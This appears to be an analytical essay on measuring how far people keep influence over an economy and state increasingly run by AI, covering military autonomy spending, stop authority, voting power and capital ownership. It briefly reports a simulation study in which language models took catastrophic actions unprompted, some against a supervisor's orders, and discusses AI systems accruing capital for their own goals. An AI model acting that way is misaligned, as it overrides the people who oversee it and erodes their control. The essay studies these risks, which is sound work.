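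"Barely better than random guessing" therefore describes the capability ratio's performance in disputes that took place. The ratio may be more informative about demands that never led to a dispute. A fitted measure has the same limit, because it is fitted to disputes in which both sides thought resistance was worth the risk. Those disputes also come from a period in which people did all the fighting. If the fitted measure shows that large armies tend to win, that tells us little about forces that need hardly any soldiers.

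The same selection would make it hard to notice the human-run side losing ground. If people came to expect to lose any confrontation, they would give way early, and the record would show no confrontations, just as it would if their position were secure.

Kenkel and Ramsay, in *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*, question the habit of adding allies' capabilities together. Members of a military coalition can leave the fighting to their partners or compete with them, so the coalition's strength depends on how much effort each member chooses to make. Their model estimates that effort from how disputes ended. Two allies with 50 units of force each have a combined 100, but if one of them holds back four fifths of its force, the enemy faces only 60.

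Soldiers can also withhold their cooperation. An army of 100,000 has the strength its size suggests only if its soldiers follow orders. States have never been able to rely on that completely, and a count of personnel doesn't measure it.

### Autonomy in a defence budget

Official figures for military autonomy are recent. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the US Department of Defense gave autonomous systems their own section for the first time. It requested 13.4 billion dollars for them, including around 9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. The 13.4 billion was about 1.4 percent of the department's total request of roughly 962 billion. The request dates from mid-2025, and spending in such a new category can grow several-fold in a year.

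The 1.4 percent figure overstates AI-run force in one respect, because it includes remotely operated aircraft for which a pilot on the ground makes every decision. These aircraft are human-run by the definitions used for the rest of the economy.

The count of AI spending is probably too low in other cases, because AI that helps to plan operations may appear under headings for communications, intelligence or general software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes one such programme, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which uses AI to take in and analyse information, with increasing speed and autonomy, so that commanders can decide faster. Software like this could influence thousands of human soldiers while costing very little compared with their pay. The US Government Accountability Office has recommended that the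 Department of Defense develop a framework to guide its investments in the programme and measure its progress, so even the department seems to have had an incomplete view of it.

The 1.4 percent also depends on what the total includes. The share would be higher if pay and upkeep were left out and autonomous systems were compared only with other purchases and research. A budget request also covers only one year's plans, which Congress can change, while a force consists of everything bought in earlier years that still works.

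### Who can start, stop or refuse

Even complete figures for spending, personnel and equipment would leave out who decides. Two imaginary coastguards can look exactly alike in the statistics:

| | First coastguard | Second coastguard |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | 1 billion dollars | 1 billion dollars |
| Staff | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Vessels | 100 | 100 |
| Who can start a patrol | A captain with a crew | An AI system |
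| Who can stop one | The captain or headquarters | One duty officer |
| If the staff refuse to work | Vessels stay in port | Patrols continue until vessels need fuel or repairs |

The second coastguard employs as many people as the first, but they are mechanics, cooks and accountants. They could still halt its work by refusing to do their jobs, but much more slowly. If a vessel runs for six weeks between services, a strike by the mechanics takes up to six weeks to have its full effect. A measure of the staff's power to refuse should therefore include how long a refusal takes to have an effect, as well as the number of people involved.

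Outsiders would struggle to tell a vessel that waits for a human decision from one that does not. Fujimoto and Benz point out that past arms control relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutron emissions to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable test exists for AI systems. Two identical vessels can run different software, and no instrument held against the hull will reveal the difference.

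Authority to stop an operation also has to work in practice. Fujimoto and Benz cite a study that tested 12 recent language models in simulations, where models took catastrophic actions without instruction, in some cases against a supervisor's commands. We can't tell from simulations built to provoke such behaviour how often a deployed system would do the same. But the study's findings are a good reason to measure how often stop orders succeed rather than count the people entitled to give them.

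Human personnel have decided the outcome of events by refusing to act. In August 1991 officers of Alpha, a special unit of the Soviet security service, declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within days. Refusal can also fail, as it did in 1989, when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed him, and his army went in under other commanders.

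Some arithmetic shows why numbers matter and why they aren't enough. If an operation needs k people, and each of them independently refuses with probability q, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>.

With q at 1 percent, the chance that at least one person refuses is 63 percent for an operation that needs 100 people, and 5 percent if 95 of those jobs are automated. But one objector seldom stops an operation, as Xu found, because somebody else can take over. If it takes ten refusals out of 100 to stop the operation, and everyone decides independently, the chance of stopping it is less than one in ten million. Mass refusals happen because soldiers talk and watch each other, and each refusal makes the next one safer.

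The useful measure is therefore the size of the smallest group of people whose joint refusal would make an operation fail, reported with how quickly it would fail and how easily the state could replace them. That group might be a few officers on each vessel for the first coastguard, and most of the mechanics in every port for the second.

The power to refuse orders belongs first to soldiers and officers, and the public benefits only if they side with it. Soldiers who can refuse to fire on a crowd can also refuse to protect an elected government, and officers have often seized power by exploiting how much others depend on them. Commanders are more limited in what they can do when their force depends on many people, but counting those people does not show whose side they would take.

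## Checking each share against influence

A share matters to the argument about disempowerment only as far as it tracks influence. Influence here means the ability to change what the economy and the state do, even against the wishes of whoever runs the other sector. A sector can influence the rest by buying things, paying for the state and for investment, withholding what others need, using force, and making the decisions itself.

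Customers influence production through their spending, so the nominal share of income is the right measure of their influence as buyers. In year 2 of the two-sector economy, at an elasticity of 0.5, carers receive 99 percent of all income, so an AI-run firm that wants revenue has to make things carers like. Their 1 percent share of output at year-1 prices would wrongly suggest that firms could ignore them. The income figure should include only what people in the sector can spend after tax and exclude profits that go to outside owners. Spending also gives people a choice only among things that are for sale, which include brands of car but not traffic laws.

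Governments depend on whoever pays the most tax, which may not be the group that earns the most income. Suppose the two sectors have equal incomes, but the state taxes profits more heavily than wages and collects 80% of its revenue from AI-run companies. The state would lose that revenue if those companies moved abroad, so their half of GDP understates how much it depends on them. Firms that rely on outside finance depend on their investors in the same way, so the AI-run sector's share of investment is of little use unless we know who supplies the money.

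| Way to influence others | Measure that comes closest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Nominal share of income after tax | Money reaches only what is for sale |
| Taxing and funding | Share of tax revenue, and of finance that people could refuse | Some payers can't stop paying, and some investors feel forced to continue |
| Withholding | Nominal share for small cuts in supply, an estimate of the damage for large ones | The sector may be unable to stop work together or for long |
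| Coercing | Share of force that fails if the sector's people refuse to take part | Those people may side with a commander against the public |
| Taking decisions | Share of important decisions that people make and could make differently | Somebody has to judge which decisions are important |

The table omits real output shares because no one can buy, fund or stop anything with a quantity valued at another year's prices. A resource share matters mainly as a measure of the power to withhold the resource, and it measures that power only if it is a share of control rather than use.

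### What a stoppage costs

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula for total output simplifies to

Y = 2 × H × A ÷ (H + A),

which gives 198 for year 2. The AI-run sector has about 1 percent of spending at that point. According to Hulten's theorem, a small loss of its output should reduce total output by the loss times that share. The following table applies the same rule to bigger losses and compares it with the formula, while care stays at 100:

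| AI-run output lost | Fall in total output, by the spending share | Fall in total output, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 8.2% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 90.8% |

Losing 99 percent of AI-run output cuts the total from 198 to 100, a fall about fifty times as large as the spending share predicts. Losing 99 percent of care cuts the total from 198 to 2, a fall of 99 percent, which is close to the 98 percent that the spending share predicts.

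The AI-run sector's share of spending was low because its output was so plentiful. As that output disappears, each remaining unit becomes more valuable, and by the time 99 percent is gone, the sector again receives half of all spending, as it did in year 1. A calculation that keeps using the 1 percent share from before the loss leaves out this increase.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend Hulten's theorem to large losses. The effect of such a loss depends on how the sector's share changes, which in turn depends on how readily buyers substitute, how producers depend on each other, and how output responds to scale. In an article for the Society for Economic Dynamics, they compare American electricity production with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales equal to roughly 3 percent of GDP, but anyone would expect losing the electricity to do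 more harm than losing the shops. They also expect a fall in electricity production to reduce GDP by much more than an equal rise would increase it.

Oil may be a historical example of a small sector with a large influence. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) points out that rapid increases in the price of oil came before almost all US recessions, although the oil sector seems too small to have had such an effect. The timing fits a sector whose customers can't quickly switch to something else, though it doesn't prove that oil caused the recessions.

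A complete stoppage of either sector brings total output to zero in the formula whenever the elasticity is 1 or less. The human-run sector, with 99 percent of spending, and the AI-run sector, with 1 percent, can therefore do the same damage if they stop altogether. At an elasticity of 2, they can't. Losing all care then costs 17 percent of total output, and losing all AI-run output costs 99 percent. (A constant elasticity is an especially strong assumption here, but the result does show how little a spending share reveals about an all-out stoppage.)

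### Carers on strike against machines that need no care

These calculations measure total output as households value it. If carers strike, patients suffer, but the AI systems don't need nursing and can go on producing. The carers' 99 percent share therefore measures how much other people depend on them. This dependence gives the carers leverage over the AI-run sector only if people who need care, such as the sector's owners, can still tell AI-run firms what to do. The AI-run sector has direct leverage over the carers, because they would have no electricity or food if it stopped.

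A human-run firm that repaired cooling systems for AI-run data centres could account for a tiny share of spending and still have more leverage over the data centres than all the carers combined. How much leverage it had would depend on whether its technicians could act together, hold out longer than the data centres, and avoid being replaced.

A port shows how these conditions work. Suppose 40 human pilots guide ships into a harbour that handles 100 million dollars of cargo a day. Their total pay is 40,000 dollars a day, or 0.04 percent of the cargo's value, yet no ship can enter without them. If the pilots strike but 10 of them keep working, those 10 can bring in the ships with the most urgent cargo, and the strike loses most of its force. If shops have three weeks of stock and the pilots have two weeks of savings, the pilots will run out of money before the shops run out of goods. And if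 the port can guide ships by remote control, the strike may only hasten the end of the pilots' jobs.

A large sector can have less usable leverage than a small one inside it. Forty pilots can meet in one room and agree to stop work, but millions of carers would find it much harder to act together, and many would refuse to leave patients without help.

Avoiding replacement is the hardest condition, because leverage gives others a reason to look for a substitute. Nottingham, in an essay on how people might lose their share of wages, takes up Trammell's point that high human wages are themselves an incentive to automate the work. The two-sector economy shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose AI systems learn to provide care as good as the carers', and each unit of it uses the same capacity as one unit of other AI-run output. The economy can then make 10,100 units of the two goods in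 any mix, and households get the most from 5,050 of each:

| At an elasticity of 0.5 | Only people can provide care | AI systems can provide it too |
|---|---|---|
| Total output Y | 198 | 5,050 |
| Carers' share of spending | 99% | 1% |
| Carers' income, in the units of Y | 196 | 50 |
| Fall in Y if all carers stop work | 100% | 1% |

Total output rises 25-fold, but the carers are much worse off, both absolutely and relative to everyone else. They may lose their leverage before they lose their share. A strike loses its force as soon as employers have AI nurses ready to use, while the carers' share falls only when those nurses start work.

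A law could reserve care work for people. Nottingham describes a model by Korinek and Suh in which society reserves some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. If there are enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even after AI could do everything, but society gives up a growing part of what it could produce. In the two-sector economy, a ban on AI nurses would preserve the carers' 99 percent and keep total output at 198 instead of 5,050. The carers' share would then depend on whoever could repeal the ban.

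### One vote in seventeen

Voting is the only area where researchers can compare a share directly with the power to decide, because the rules are written down. The European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, began in 1958 with six members. In its Council of Ministers, Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1, for a total of 17. When the Council used weighted voting, a proposal from the European Commission needed 12 votes to pass.

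Luxembourg had 5.9 percent of the votes but could never decide an outcome. It could have changed the result only if the other members had cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that this textbook example holds only for that procedure. In policy areas that needed no Commission proposal, a weighted decision required 12 votes and the approval of four countries. Germany, France and Italy had the 12 votes but needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. Many other decisions required unanimity until the end of 1965, according to CVCE (2006), a research centre on European integration. Luxembourg could block any of those just as Germany could.

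Alliances also affected influence. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg cooperated closely, and the 2018 paper calculates how influence would have changed if they had settled their position by majority and then cast their 5 votes together. It uses the Shapley-Shubik index, which is the chance that a country turns a losing coalition into a winning one when countries join in random order. Luxembourg's score rises from 0 to 10 percent, well above its share of the votes, because its vote could decide the group's position.

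Luxembourg's share of the Council's votes and its power moved in opposite directions. CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council* lists its votes as 1 in 1958 and 2 from 1973, when three more countries joined and the total rose to 58. Its share fell to 3.4 percent. But passing a Commission proposal now required 41 votes, and the four largest countries had 40 between them, so Luxembourg could decide the outcome for the first time.

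People could face the same problem in a company or agency that they run with AI systems. Suppose a board has 100 votes, 70 cast by AI systems and 30 by people, and needs 60 to act. If the AI systems always agree with each other, the human votes decide nothing. If they split evenly, with 35 votes on each side, neither side can reach 60 without human votes. The human share is 30 percent in both cases, so anyone measuring it should also record how often human votes changed a result.

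Some influence doesn't come from votes. In June 1965 France began a seven-month boycott of the Council because, according to CVCE, it feared that majority voting would endanger the principles of the common agricultural policy. Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, who held the Council's presidency, kept the countries talking and proposed the compromise that ended the boycott. The compromise gave each member an informal veto whenever a vote affected its vital national interests. France had too few votes to win this veto by voting, with 4 out of 17, but it won it by staying away because the other five members had no way to replace France.

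### Farmers with one percent of GDP

Farming is the closest example in rich countries of a protected sector that has already shrunk. It produces 1 to 2 percent of GDP in most of them, but in the European Union it uses well over a third of the land and receives about a third of the common budget. When farmers blocked roads with tractors in early 2024, the European Commission withdrew a plan to cut pesticide use and relaxed several environmental rules. Farmers had far more influence than their nominal share of GDP would suggest.

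Farmers' share of land evidently isn't enough to explain their influence. Norway farms only about 3 percent of its land and gives its farmers some of the heaviest support in the rich world, while Australia uses around half of its land for farming and gives some of the lightest. Support is an imperfect measure of influence, though, since Australian farmers export a great deal and may care more about open markets than about subsidies.

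Food is also much like AI-run output in year 2. It takes a small part of spending because it is plentiful, but losing most of it would be a catastrophe. Governments therefore have a reason to keep farms in business. Individual farmers still have little bargaining power, because milk spoils, crops need selling, and supermarkets can buy from a neighbour or from abroad. When the farmers blocked roads with tractors, they made trouble for other people without giving up a season's income.

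Governments in poor countries, where farmers are numerous, have often taxed them, while rich countries with few farmers subsidise them. The best-known explanation builds on the economist Mancur Olson's argument, made in the 1960s, that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. If 1 million farmers each receive a subsidy of 10,000 dollars a year, it costs each of 100 million other people 100 dollars a year, and few of them will campaign against it. With 20 million farmers and 80 million other people, the same subsidy costs each of the others 2,500 dollars, and they probably will. By this logic, a shrinking sector can gain political weight because it becomes cheaper for everyone else to support.

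This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a human-run sector. If carers became a small minority, other voters might subsidise them generously and hardly notice the cost. But farmers got their subsidies from governments run by people who answered to voters and remembered food shortages. By Olson's logic, the owners of AI companies would have just as much of an advantage, since they are few and have a great deal at stake. And farmers' success on farm policy doesn't show that they can steer the rest of the economy.

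### Owners nobody needs

Many people expect that human influence could survive without human work, because people would own the machines. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out one version of this argument. Once AI does all labour, including starting companies, and everyone has equally good AI advisers, all investors should earn about the same return. Everyone's capital then grows at about the same rate, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was. If people own everything at the start, they still own everything a century later. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a similar objection to Kulveit and colleagues, that people may lose their wages but some will keep earning a large income from capital.

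The economist Robin Hanson gives another reason to expect AI systems to respect this ownership. In *Prefer Law to Values*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares people facing a future of far more capable machines to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices and protection from theft, and they needn't care much about their neighbours' values. Hanson thinks people could live well off their property for a long time if AI systems settle their own disputes under the same law that protects people.

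*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains why AI systems might defend such a law. It proposes companies that people own and AI systems run. These companies would need secure property and reliable contracts to profit from trade, so they would have their own reasons to stop an AI system that broke the rules. On this view, people would be protected even if they weren't useful to anyone, as long as their property was hard to take without damaging a system that the AI systems rely on.

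But retirement is a favourable comparison, because pensioners vote, and the people who support them have elderly parents and expect to grow old. AI systems would have no such ties. A shared legal system can also leave some people out. Colonial governments protected settlers' property while taking land from indigenous peoples. The Oxford economist Carvalho regards the cultural devastation of those societies as the closest precedent for the damage AI could do.

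Beren (2024) uses a different precedent in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics in almost every society. If capital were enough to keep power, they should have dominated the industrial economy too. Instead, within 100 to 200 years they had little or no influence, and in some countries they lost it without any violence.

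One reason Beren gives is that the form of capital changed. Factories and railways earned far more than land, and most of the gains went to newcomers. Aristocrats could in theory have bought a share of everything, as investors do now with index funds, but such funds mostly hold large established companies. Nobody can buy a share in every start-up, and in a period of fast change the growth may come from start-ups.

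Owners also rarely capture the full value of what they rent out. Suppose one AI-run firm would pay up to 60 for some computing capacity and another would pay up to 40. An owner who can't tell them apart earns the most by charging both 40. The first firm keeps 20, which it can invest. Beren expects AI systems to build up their own capital from such leftovers. But if people own that firm too, the 20 still belongs to people. It leaves human control only if AI systems can own property or use a firm's money for their own purposes. Arbel and colleagues require human owners for their companies, but expect some owners to reward AI managers by letting them use part of the assets for the managers' own goals.

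Beren adds that even a small leak is enough to erode the original owners' share over time, since each round of growth reduces it further. If they keep 99 percent of their share in each round, it halves after 69 rounds, whereas if they keep 50 percent, it drops below 1 percent after seven. The argument is therefore much stronger if leaks are large. Beren thinks that established owners have probably captured less than half of the value in past transitions, but gives no measurement.

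People could lose their share of capital without any leak, just by living off it. Suppose all capital earns 30 percent a year, people spend 3 percent of their wealth annually, and AI systems that already own some capital reinvest everything. People's wealth grows by 27 percent a year but still halves relative to the AI systems' wealth in about 30 years. This doesn't affect the Astral Codex Ten argument if people own everything from the start and AI systems never acquire anything, but the argument depends heavily on that condition.

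Several readers of Beren's essay dispute its history, pointing out that the descendants of European nobles are still rich on average. Others reply that this counts mainly the families that survived, and leaves out the French royals, the Qing dynasty and most of the minor landowners who once lived off rents. Beren accepts that many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did, with modern medicine and easy travel, but they have lost their power over everyone else.

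Hanson expects people's property to buy them a "comfortable if not central place" in the future. He and Beren agree that people could be rich and have little influence, but they differ over whether the comfort would last. *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author David Duvenaud told Wiblin in an interview that a few people might nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, without producing anything or deciding what happens. He isn't sure that anyone would respect their property in practice, though it would be very cheap to keep them alive. He compares them to kings who in theory owned everything but ended up as figureheads.

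The same dispute came up when readers discussed the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Matthew Barnett argued that people could trade peacefully with AI systems even after their labour lost its value, because the law would let them own other things. Ian Turner asked what "peacefully and lawfully" would mean if people had also lost their part in the courts and the use of force. He was questioning Barnett's assumption that the law would hold, and neither an income share nor a share of capital can show whether it would.

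The best reply to Beren comes from a commenter who assumes that AI systems faithfully serve their owners. The commenter argues that aristocrats lost out partly because industrialists and managers had their own interests and knew more than the owners did. If a fixed share of the industrialists and workers had worked to enrich the aristocrats, the aristocrats would have kept that share of the economy. This is a good objection, but in this scenario people keep their influence because they control decisions. If they had ownership without that control, they would lose influence as the aristocrats did.

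It would also preserve the influence only of people who own something. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that under full automation, only a global and highly progressive tax on capital is likely to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become unusually generous. When he wrote, Americans couldn't use their retirement accounts to invest directly in the AI company xAI, but the sultan of Oman could invest in it directly. Generosity might be enough to make people comfortable. *By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, 1 percent of it could give every person on Earth the equivalent of 500,000 dollars. The recipients would be well off, but they couldn't insist on another payment.

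### Do votes outlast wages?

Arbel and colleagues rely on politics where ownership falls short. Even if AI-run companies came to control much of the economy, people could still vote, elect representatives and pass laws. They could tax the companies and share out the money, keep AI out of critical sectors, or allow a company to grow only after it had shown it could be trusted. People would not need a wage or shares to use these powers. The governor's order that held up data-centre approvals in Texas was an example of such political power.

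Voters can also use their political rights to change the economic shares. In the two-sector economy, they could ban AI nurses and keep carers at 99 percent of spending, or allow AI nurses and tax AI-run output to support the carers. With total output at 5,050, a tax that took 4 percent of it would give the carers 202, slightly more than their whole income under the ban, on top of anything they still earned. Allowing AI nurses would make nearly everyone richer but leave the carers dependent on the tax.

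Beren partly agrees and expects people's political power to outlast their economic power, with states passing on some of the wealth. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident, because they think states have served people partly because they needed them. A state that gets its revenue from AI-run companies and its security from machines could keep holding elections while responding less and less to the results. Luxembourg, for example, kept its vote during years when that vote could not change any decision on a Commission proposal.

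Arbel and colleagues answer that the alternatives are no safer. AI will become a large part of the economy in any case, and the profits could otherwise go to the few companies that develop it. The registered companies they propose would at least have known owners and assets that a court could seize. Registration matters for voting too, because a legislature can't tax or license AI systems that the authorities can't identify.

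No country has tested whether people can keep political rights after the state stops needing them. Retired people and people too ill to work keep their votes, but they live in states that other people run. Voters should probably pass laws securing these rights while tax inspectors, judges and police are still mostly human, because those officials could make an AI-run company pay if it refused. Beren expects the transition to take many decades or even centuries. If it happens faster, voters will have to pass the laws before the loss of influence shows up in any share of GDP.
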